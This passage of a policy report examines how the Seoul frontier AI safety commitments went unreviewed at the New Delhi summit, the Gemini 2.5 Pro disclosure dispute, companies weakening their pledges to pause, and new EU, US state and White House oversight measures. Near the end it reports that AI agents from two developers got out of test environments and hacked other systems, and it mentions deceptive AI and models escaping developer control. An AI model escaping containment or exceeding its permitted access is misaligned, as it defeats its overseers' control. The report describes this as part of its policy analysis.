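Nolan (2026) nevertheless calls the pledges "a pair of safety commitments" in the Fortune article *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Their connection to safety is indirect at best. Data on how people use AI could help researchers judge whether safeguards work, but the companies promised statistics on economic adoption. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and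 hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, said people had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of that had reached the official outcome.

Signing in New Delhi did not release any company from its Seoul commitments, and no official text cancelled them.

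### Does the International AI Safety Report count as a stocktake?

The summit had a serious account of safety frameworks available to it in the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February 2026, in time for the UK government to showcase it in New Delhi. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and AISI helped to run the secretariat.

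Bengio and colleagues describe the Seoul commitments in one sentence, then summarise twelve signatories' frameworks in a table that lists the risks each framework covers and what the company will do at each level of risk. The entries differ a good deal. According to the table, Meta stops development at its highest level of risk, while Nvidia requires a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee, such as its own AI ethics committee. Bengio and colleagues do not compare the entries with paragraph IV of the Seoul text, though a reader could.

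They do report some conduct. In 2025, several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution. This is evidence that some frameworks affect decisions, which cannot be shown by scores based on the documents alone. However, the evidence comes from the companies and does not cover models for which they announced no such warning.

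Twenty-one months after Seoul, the report by Bengio and colleagues, backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations, could not establish whether the signatories were meeting their commitments. Outside assessments of whether companies follow their frameworks "so far remain limited", they write, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standard audits exist. They list the extent to which companies are meeting their voluntary commitments as a gap in the evidence.

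The report's presentation of the numbers also hides companies' failures to publish frameworks. The text mentions sixteen signatories at Seoul and the table lists twelve frameworks, so a reader could conclude that only four companies published nothing. But two of the twelve frameworks belong to companies that signed later. Bengio and colleagues call the twelve "a subset" of the signatories and do not name the eight without a framework.

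This can still be called a partial stocktake, because it connects the companies' frameworks to the main promise in the Seoul text, but it is not a review. Governments asked the experts to inform them by synthesizing the science, not to check companies. The experts set no test for compliance and did not make a finding on each signatory. They also avoid specific policy recommendations, so they could not have called on the eight to publish. Nine signatories, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, were among the industry reviewers of the draft, although the writers had full discretion over the content.

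The stocktake cannot be credited to the summit, because the summit's declaration does not mention the report. Vaishnaw, however, had written one of the report's forewords. In it he highlighted thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises a particular response if a model reaches a threshold. Companies had made similar promises at Seoul. He also called risk management frameworks around the world "still immature". The commitments he announced later that month contain no thresholds or if-then promises.

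### Frontier safety at the Imperial Hotel

As in Paris, much of the discussion of frontier safety took place in a hotel. On the evening of 19 February, hours after Vaishnaw's announcement, the group AI Safety Connect and the consultancy DGA Group held an industry event at The Imperial. New Kerala's *Industry Leaders Chart Frontier AI Safety Path at Delhi Summit*, a news agency story based on the organisers' release, describes two panels.

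The first panel was about how companies make safety decisions on advanced systems, many of which they now test in live use. Leaders from Google DeepMind, ServiceNow and Mastercard took part. The second panel dealt with differences between national rules. It included three Seoul signatories, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and a body of their home government, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. Signatories had promised to give such bodies details that they withhold from the public. Nothing in the published account suggests that anyone raised that promise.

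The account also does not mention anyone presenting a safety framework. The speakers may have described parts of theirs, since it would be hard to discuss safety decisions at Google DeepMind without doing so. A participant at the Paris summit reported that some companies explained their frameworks at hotel sessions, but no similar report from New Delhi turned up.

Cyrus Hodes, a co-founder of AI Safety Connect, welcomed the new commitments but told the audience that they "do not yet address the hard questions" of how developers make safety decisions, how they assess risks before release, and how they hold each other accountable when something goes wrong. Companies had promised at Seoul to publish answers to the first two. The organisers ended by asking companies to bring something concrete to the next conversation, such as a commitment, a pilot project or a metric. They did not ask for a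 progress report on the commitments that several companies in the room had already made.

For the New Delhi summit, the answer to all four questions is therefore no. The organisers gave nobody a mandate to check the commitments, stated no criteria, examined no signatory and published no findings. The answers for Paris were the same, though that summit had at least included the Seoul commitments in its programme.

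### Why India chose other subjects

India decided well in advance not to centre its summit on corporate promises. The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*, on a preparatory meeting, says the aim was to avoid "replicating the global discourse" on subjects such as voluntary commitments and big investment announcements. The organisers wanted to find uses of AI that help teachers, farmers and health workers, and to spread them across regions. The summit still produced both voluntary commitments and more than $200 billion in investment announcements.

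There was a good case for the change of subject. Earlier summits had dealt mainly with how a few companies build the most capable models, while most countries were worried about whether they would benefit from AI at all. Brookings attributes the shift from safety to wider use to a fear, in much of the world, of being excluded by cost, regulation or systems that do not fit local needs. The Press Information Bureau (2026), the Indian government's press office, wrote during the summit that leadership in AI was "no longer confined to traditional centres of power". As the first host from the Global South, India could reasonably put poorer countries' priorities first.

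The Global AI Impact Commons, a collection of AI projects that have already worked somewhere, is one example of what India wanted. One entry describes Adalat AI, a tool used in Indian courtrooms, and what another country would need to copy it. African courts with a similar common law tradition are now trying it. For a justice ministry with a backlog of cases, such an entry is more useful than a table of safety frameworks.

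India also had less responsibility for the Seoul commitments than earlier hosts. No Indian company had signed them, and India had not joined the leaders' declaration at Seoul. Publicly naming the companies that had failed to publish would also have been awkward, since India was courting foreign AI companies much as France had. OpenAI agreed during the summit to become the first customer of a new Indian data centre business, and Anthropic announced an office in Bengaluru.

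But Indians have as much reason as anyone to want safe models. Anthropic disclosed at the time that India had become its second-largest market. If a developer releases a model that can help someone build a biological weapon, people outside the developer's home country are also at risk.

### Critics and the lack of follow-through

Several critics complained that the summit created no way to hold anyone to its results. In DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), Konstantinos Komaitis argues that the declaration sets out principles without accountability mechanisms, and that a declaration "is only as good as its follow-through". The declaration also ignores two UN bodies that might have provided some follow-through, the new scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to meet in Geneva that July. The Internet Freedom Foundation,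 an Indian digital rights group, wrote that the summit "promises little more than spectacle", according to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026).

Komaitis concedes that earlier summits had not produced binding standards either and that New Delhi followed their model. This weakens the complaint about enforcement, which applies to the whole series. The complaint about follow-through is stronger, because following up does not require binding rules. In the Paris statement, governments at least named later meetings where they would follow up on their own commitments. In New Delhi they looked forward only to "continued cooperation" in turning their aspirations into action, without setting a date or naming a responsible body.

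### Plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the Geneva summit in June 2027, when the New Delhi pledge on usage statistics falls due. As of early December 2026, web searches had found no Swiss announcement of a plan to check either that pledge or the Seoul commitments.

The Swiss Federal Council's first statement, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), assigned two departments to prepare the event and work with India on it. In New Delhi, President Guy Parmelin told reporters that Geneva would focus on AI and international law, with an emphasis on commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. He also urged smaller countries to organise so that a few major powers do not control how the world governs AI. That agenda could include a review of companies' commitments but does not require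 one.

ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), which drew on a consultation, recommends a small number of practical results with a "credible follow-up" mechanism. The organisers submitted it to a Swiss government forum in April, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*, which adds that the findings reflect recurring themes and not a representative survey. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* describes a separate consultation in which participants from Asia asked whether anyone would track progress on commitments and carry it forward to Geneva. Singh and colleagues go further and suggest an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would audit AI models independently, but they see little appetite among the leading AI powers for a global watchdog.

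Switzerland is not the home government of any Seoul signatory, so it has no claim under paragraph VII to information that companies withhold from the public. Parmelin said that Switzerland would work closely on the Geneva summit with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. The Emirates does have such a claim, because it is home to two signatories, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

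## Disputed compliance and rewritten promises

The summits appointed no reviewer, so nobody was responsible for ruling on accusations that a signatory had broken its commitments. British parliamentarians accused Google of this in 2025. Around the same time, several developers rewrote their safety frameworks and weakened their promises to stop, which are the hardest of the Seoul commitments to keep.

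### The Gemini 2.5 Pro dispute

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro six weeks after the Paris summit without a safety report, and boasted that the model beat rivals by "meaningful margins". Two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed out that the company had promised such reports to the White House, under a G7 code and at Seoul. Most of the dates below come from TIME, from Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, and from *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by PauseAI, the campaign group behind the later complaint. Nolan and Kahn reported the statement of 2 April, and the July dates come from the government's written answers to parliament.

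| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model to the public as "experimental" |
| 2 April | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model before release and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card (a summary of a model and its tests) that mentions no outside testing |
| 28 April | Google adds 17 pages of test results and mentions outside testers without naming them |
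| Late June | Google publishes a longer report |
| 2 and 7 July | The UK government answers three parliamentary questions |
| 29 August | PauseAI's British branch publishes an open letter |

In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), 60 parliamentarians (now 63) accused Google DeepMind, the division that builds Gemini, of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. They asked the company to accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for safety reports, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders who test each model.

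PauseAI argued that Google had violated the "spirit" of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment, and had "explicitly" violated paragraph VIII, on explaining how outsiders take part. The first charge is weak because Google said it had tested the model before release, and signatories promised to consider outside results only "as appropriate".

The charge under paragraph VIII is stronger, but "explicitly" overstates it. Google had refused to tell reporters whether any government had tested the model, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to explain. However, the paragraph does not require companies to name testers, and Google could also point to a sentence in its framework about using outside evaluators where it needed their expertise. Paragraph VII, on public transparency about how companies carry out their commitments, would have fitted the complaint at least as well. Google's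 clearest failing was that it published late, but no paragraph sets a deadline for this kind of disclosure.

Google's explanation for the delay makes its position look worse. Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch on 3 April that the model had no safety report because it was an experimental release, and that a model card would follow at the full launch. Days earlier, Google had offered the model to all of its free users, hundreds of millions of people. The Seoul text does not define deployment, but most people would count a release that wide as deployment.

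OpenAI avoided a similar problem by saying that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" when it declined to publish a safety report for it. The commitments cover only frontier models. Google could hardly have made the same argument, because it was advertising its model as the best available.

Other companies had similar lapses. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a report on its Deep Research tool, as long as Google took to publish its first model card. Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that the group had chosen Google because it was nearby. DeepMind is based in London.

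A Google DeepMind spokesperson replied that the company was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". The company also finally named AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as some of the testers, but said AISI had received the model only after the public release. This did not break the Seoul commitments, which refer to sharing information with a company's home government, because AISI is British and Google's home government is that of the United States.

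Later evidence suggests that some outside testing came late too. According to a company survey reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the deepest access any outside tester had was to a preview version labelled "05-06", with safety filters switched off. If the label means 6 May, that version came six weeks after the public first used the model. The longest continuous access reported in the survey lasted between three and five weeks.

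### The government's answer

Parliamentarians had asked the UK government about Google before the letter appeared. In a question reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), one asked whether the technology secretary would talk to the company about its compliance. Another question, also on Parallel Parliament, was what assessment the secretary had made of Google's compliance in relation to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A third, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), was how the government would help ensure that all the signatories honoured their promises.

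Feryal Clark, a junior minister, began all three answers with the same sentence: "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements." Clark added that AISI was discussing with the major developers how they were implementing their frameworks. None of the answers contains a finding on Google. In two of them, Clark welcomed Google's "recently published framework" for its attention to the risk of deceptive AI. This was evidently the February 2025 version, in which Google had weakened its promise to pause.

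AISI may have formed a view in private, but publishing one would have been awkward because its access to models depends on the companies. In an October 2025 answer on Parallel Parliament, another minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that AISI tests models "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" and had tested more than 30. If AISI had publicly found Google in breach, it might have had to wait longer for access to the next Gemini model. In January 2026, a parliamentarian said that Google had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, its next major model, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with theirs. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on such access, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

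Web searches found no ruling on the dispute by AISI or any government, and Google never conceded that it had broken a promise.

Google's practice did move towards two of the letter's three demands. In November 2025 it published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and in December Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among Gemini 3's external testers. Google also changed its deployment rule. Under the February 2025 framework, a model with dangerous capabilities needed an approved safety case before "general availability", a phrase that might leave out experimental releases. The next version, published 24 days after the letter, required one before any "external" deployment. Google did not credit the letter for this change, which had probably been in preparation before the letter appeared. The new version still had no timetable for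 publishing safety reports.

### Promises that depend on rivals or on cost

The Gemini dispute was about when Google should disclose its tests. Two of the frameworks published just before the Paris summit attached conditions to the company's promise to stop. How much such a promise binds a company is a harder question than when it should disclose tests.

In the introduction to its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". In its framework that month, Meta promised to limit access to some models to a small number of experts and to protect those models from hacking and theft, but only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable".

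Paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments has no exception for cost or for competitors' behaviour. If a company cannot keep a model's risk below its threshold, it has promised not to develop or deploy the model. Meta's condition is compatible with this if it means that the company stops when adequate security costs too much. But it could also mean that Meta has done all it promised once further security becomes too expensive, and may carry on even if the risk is still above the threshold.

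Google's condition is broader because it applies to the protocols as a whole. Paragraph IV requires companies to set out what they intend to do, and a company that might not adopt its own framework has not done that. Still, Google would have broken the promise only if it had used the clause, and there is no public sign that it did.

There is a serious argument for attaching conditions to these promises. Suppose a rival has already released a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, with few safeguards. A second company that withholds an equally capable model gives up income and influence, and the amateur uses the rival's model anyway. Similarly, one company's excellent security achieves little if a thief can take an equivalent model from another company. Google recommends very strong security for models that could fully automate AI research, but writes that the whole field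 must adopt it.

The argument is weaker when each additional system brings its own danger. For example, a second model that could escape its developer's control adds to the danger whatever the first company did. Google seems to accept this. Since September 2025 it has considered rivals' models when judging safeguards against misuse, but it does not list them among the factors for judging how to deploy models that could greatly speed up AI research.

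Conditions can also lower standards gradually. If one company relaxes its safeguards because a competitor's are weak, the competitor can later cite the first company's example. Both can end up with less protection than either would have chosen, even if they act in good faith.

At Seoul, sixteen companies made the same promises on the same day, which should have eased the fear of acting alone. But each company also needed to know whether the others were keeping their word, which a summit review could have established. Without a review, nobody was responsible for establishing the fact on which Google had made its adoption depend, so Google could decide for itself whether the condition was met.

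### How Google rewrote its promise to pause

Google DeepMind lists all four versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* by date on its website, so anyone can compare *Version 1.0* with *Version 2.0* (2025), *Version 3.0* (2025) and *Version 3.1* (2026).

| Version | If safeguards are not ready | Role of other developers | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 17 May 2024 | Google "would put on hold" deployment or development, or use additional protocols to the same end | None stated | First version |
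| 2.0, 4 February 2025 | Google's response "may involve" a hold | Adoption may depend on them; security may be lower if similar models are widely available | Approved safety case before general release; measures against deceptive AI |
| 3.0, 22 September 2025 | No sentence about a hold | Their safeguards help to determine what risk is acceptable | Threshold for harmful manipulation; safety cases for some large internal deployments |
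| 3.1, 17 April 2026 | No sentence about a hold | As in 3.0 | Earlier thresholds for lesser harms; stronger security |

Google's original promise was less absolute than critics sometimes suggest, because the company could choose "additional protocols", such as more precise tests, over a pause. But Google did commit that its models would not reach dangerous capabilities without appropriate security, and that it would not deploy them without appropriate safeguards. In version 2.0, Google wrote instead that its response "may involve" a pause. It removed that sentence from version 3.0, along with the clause about adoption depending on others.

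Google also became less specific about testing. In version 1.0 it aimed to test its models after every three months of fine-tuning and after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in data and algorithms. In version 2.0 it intended to test them "regularly".

However, the later versions are in some ways stricter about releases than the first. Since version 2.0, an internal body has had to approve a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached one of Google's thresholds. Version 3.0 extended this to large internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research because, Google DeepMind (2025) explained, such deployments can also pose risk. Under version 3.0, a risk was acceptable "if, for example," Google judged its safeguards and security adequate. Version 3.1 removed the words "for example", so the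 criteria now read as requirements.

In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the GovAI team judged version 3.1 a meaningful improvement overall. They welcomed its earlier thresholds and its protections against insiders, but criticised Google for not explaining who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree.

Google still has a process, as paragraph IV asks, for releasing a model only if it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Its policy on development is weaker. Under versions 3.0 and 3.1, Google can continue developing a dangerous model if its security is adequate, and it may treat security as adequate when it matches what other companies apply to similar models. This implies that Google should stop developing a model that fails the test, but paragraph IV calls for "explicit processes", and the sentence that Google deleted met that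 requirement better than an implication does.

METR judged Google more favorably. Its comparison of December 2025, three months after version 3.0, still counted Google among the companies with conditions for halting both deployment and development. The industry also continued to describe pausing as normal. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, of which Google is a founding member, described thresholds in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* as helping to determine when developers "should pause or otherwise restrict" their work.

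### Whether the Seoul text allows such changes

A company accused of abandoning paragraph IV, which contains the promise to stop, has a defence in the Seoul text. Signatories agreed that their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes may evolve. A lawyer could therefore argue that the promise to stop is only an approach, which the company may replace with another.

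This defence holds only if the new approach still meets the outcome of companies effectively managing the risks of their models, and if the company explains its reasons in public. A developer could fairly claim to have kept its word if it published a careful argument for replacing a pause with something better, but not if it quietly deleted its promise to pause.

Google did only part of this. It left its old versions online and announced version 3.0 publicly. But that version's "Past Updates and Changes" section lists only two earlier version numbers and their dates, with no reason for removing the sentence about a hold. According to the GovAI post, version 3.1 was the only one Google issued without a press release.

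### Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

In the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, reviewers found that Google DeepMind and three other companies had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally" as their models approached danger, and that some of the four had made their pledges depend on competitors. Google's own documents confirm this in its case.

The finding is harder to test for the other companies because the index's summary doesn't quote the old or new wording. The promises on the left below are the ones Stelling and colleagues found in the companies' 2025 frameworks.

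| Company | Promise in 2025 | Reviewers' criticism in July 2026 | What the company added or improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause training of more capable models if safeguards are not ready | A "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0 | Risk Reports, with outside review in some conditions |
| OpenAI | "Halt further development" at its critical threshold | A weaker pledge; leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group | Broader risk assessment and outside testing |
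| Meta | Stop development if safeguards fail, for a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat | A weaker pledge; thresholds that nobody can measure | More detail on how it identifies threats |

The evidence is strongest for Anthropic. The reviewers identify the early 2026 version in which it changed its promise and recommend that it reverse the change. They make the same recommendation to Google DeepMind. Their main recommendations to OpenAI and Meta concern other matters, such as measurable thresholds, which suggests that they considered those two companies' retreats less clear or less urgent.

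Anthropic's new Risk Reports are progress on paragraphs VII and VIII, which cover transparency and the role of outsiders, and the GovAI post cites them as an example for Google. But they do not replace what paragraph IV calls for, because a report can inform the public that a model is dangerous, whereas preventing the danger requires a decision not to build or release the model.

The word "uniquely" made Meta's promise depend on its rivals from the start. The 2025 wording already fell short of the plain language of paragraph IV, though Meta could weaken its pledge further.

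By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Hassabis had said he would support a pause too. According to the institute, all these statements were conditional on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that outsiders could verify. No company offered to stop first, and none of the proposals settled what would trigger a pause or who would decide to end it.

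Hassabis went further in July. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes his plan for an American body that would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. A coordinated pause would probably do more good than a pause by one company, since nobody could gain by ignoring it. It is also much easier for a chief executive to support than the promise the same companies made at Seoul, which was to stop whether or not anyone else did, because a coordinated pause requires nothing of a company until governments and competitors have acted.

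### Why the promises became weaker

The lack of a summit review cannot explain the first of these changes. Google changed "would" to "may involve" on 4 February 2025, and Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that day that the new version came ahead of the Paris summit. Meta's conditions also date from that month. Both companies chose their wording before the summit took place, although its programme may already have led them to expect little scrutiny.

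Competition is a better explanation. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that companies were under growing pressure to be first and to dominate, and that safety standards were falling across the industry. The companies' own wording also refers to competitors, in Google's clause about other organisations and Meta's "uniquely". It would be odd for firms to write such conditions into public documents if rivals did not matter to the decision, though firms do have an interest in blaming their rivals.

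Political pressure for safety also fell. The new US administration had cancelled the previous president's executive order on AI, and Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that policies for growth should come first. In Britain, Peter Kyle had said while campaigning in 2024 that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. He became technology secretary, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans for regulation to stay closer to Washington.

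The promises had also become harder to keep. In version 1.0 of its framework, Google expected to have it in place "well before these risks materialize". Two years later, according to the Future of Life Institute, developers had built models that they considered too dangerous to release without tight restrictions. A promise to stop is easy to keep while every model is far below the threshold, but as models approach it, the company has to choose between the promise and a product. This would have been true whatever the summits did.

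A review could still have affected how companies retreated from their commitments. Anyone comparing the two versions can see the change from "would" to "may involve", and an official could have asked Google about it in Paris. The Gemini dispute shows that publicity has some effect. Google named its testers on the day the letter appeared, after months of refusing to tell reporters whether AISI was one of them. But Google only had to disclose information it already had. There is much less reason to think that an embarrassing paragraph in a summit report would have persuaded Google, Anthropic or OpenAI to hold back a valuable model while competitors released theirs.

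The July 2026 index's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU, although four of them had weakened their pledges to pause. Miller concluded from the Gemini dispute that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that Britain needed regulation. In September 2026, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was still asking the government whether such commitments "remain sufficient" or whether it was considering new legal requirements.

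## Laws and government agreements that require frameworks or outside checks

The European Union and California had already made parts of the Seoul commitments law by the time British MPs asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Several officials now have powers over the conduct that the Seoul commitments cover, though none is responsible for checking the commitments themselves.

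| Measure | Main duty | Who checks | Penalty | Start | Seoul signatories it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Assess and reduce severe risks; under the Code, give the Commission a framework | The European Commission's AI Office | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025, enforcement 2 August 2026 | Any that offers a covered model in the EU |
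| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | Probably the largest American developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | A new state office; attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 | Probably the same companies |
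| White House accord | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | The auditor each company hires | None | Signed 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| G7 reporting scheme | Answer a questionnaire | Nobody | None | February 2025 | Five in the first round |

### The European Union

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents. These rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

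Article 55 does not mention safety frameworks. They appear in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary way of showing compliance. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the Code's chapter on safety and security. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute republished, the chairs and vice-chairs say they are independent experts whom the Commission had appointed nine months earlier. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

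The chapter requires more than the Seoul text in several places. Developers must define measurable tiers of risk and may proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. At least once a year, they must assess whether their framework is adequate and whether they have followed it, and record any lapses and the reasons for them. When they change the framework, they must record how and why in a changelog. Stelling and colleagues had complained that without such logs, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment. Developers must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they searched and found no one qualified.

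The Code gives the public less than developers promised at Seoul. Developers give the AI Office the full framework, but they need to publish only a summary, and only where publishing it helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists eight of the original sixteen Seoul signatories as having signed the whole Code: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the four later Seoul signatories are not on the list. Companies that have not signed the Code must still comply with the EU AI Act, but have to prove their compliance another way.

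Mistral AI and IBM had not published a qualifying framework by the end of 2025. Both signed the Code, which requires them to give the AI Office the kind of document they promised at Seoul if they offer a model with systemic risk in the EU. The safety chapter does not apply to companies without such a model, so signing the Code does not by itself show that either company must produce a framework.

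The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Prović (2025) argued in *From Code to Compliance* that the Code's success would depend on the political will and institutional capacity to enforce it. Reuters reported on 4 December 2026, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations may be an early test of enforcement, but some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts conduct during testing outside the Commission's authority.

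### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, comes closest to the main Seoul promise. Its full duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must publish a framework on how they set thresholds, apply safeguards, protect unreleased model weights and use outside assessors. They must also comply with the framework, a duty that is the legal counterpart to paragraph VI of the Seoul text, on adherence. Developers may redact sensitive details but must describe the kind of information removed and justify the removal.

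The law would also have settled much of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. It requires a large developer to publish a report on a new frontier model on or before the day it deploys the model, summarizing its risk assessments and the role outsiders played. Deploying a model means making it available for others to use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google could have tried to claim that exception for its "experimental" release, but the claim would have been hard to defend because the release was so wide.

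A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. In September 2025, a little over three months before this duty began, Google removed its sentence about putting models on hold.

Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that private plaintiffs nevertheless cited the law in a class action against OpenAI over a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Their claim rests on a state computer fraud law.

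Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation of a developer's own framework. The penalty could reward vague drafting, because the attorney general could try to prove that a company broke a promise to stop at a precise threshold, but would have nothing to prove against a company that said it "may consider" stopping. Companies can also keep their strongest promises out of the legal document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older policy, which then contained its promise to pause training, as a voluntary one.

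New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, ended up close to California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That prohibition would have been the closest equivalent in American law to paragraph IV, the promise to stop. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with legislators, and the final version dropped the prohibition.

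The final act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large frontier developers and report every year. California has no comparable supervisor. Its emergency services office receives incident reports and summaries of risks from models that companies use internally, but will publish only anonymised, combined information about incidents.

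### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg proposed the accord and circulated the draft. All six companies had signed the Seoul commitments, though Nvidia joined late. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon, also Seoul signatories, did not sign the accord, though they had guests at the White House lunch where the leaders agreed it.

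Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. An internal team makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports.

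The internal team may be new for some developers, since seven of the twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored zero for involving internal audit in their frameworks. But Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) point out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised them.

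The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They will form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. The January date is only a target for the board committee's first compliance meeting, which the companies "will aim" to hold by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

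The order of these dates is awkward because a company can hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards the auditor will apply. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Published accounts of the accord mention no duty to release the auditors' findings. Each company also chooses its own auditor, so it could pick a lenient one.

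In October, the task force, which Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs, told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But Duball found that the administration had announced no enforcement mechanism for the accord.

The US government has also gained early access to some models, which is relevant to the Seoul promise to share information with home governments. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions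 About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. A home government can therefore stop a release, although the administration has refused to publish information about how its testing framework works.

### The G7 scheme and Britain's proposal

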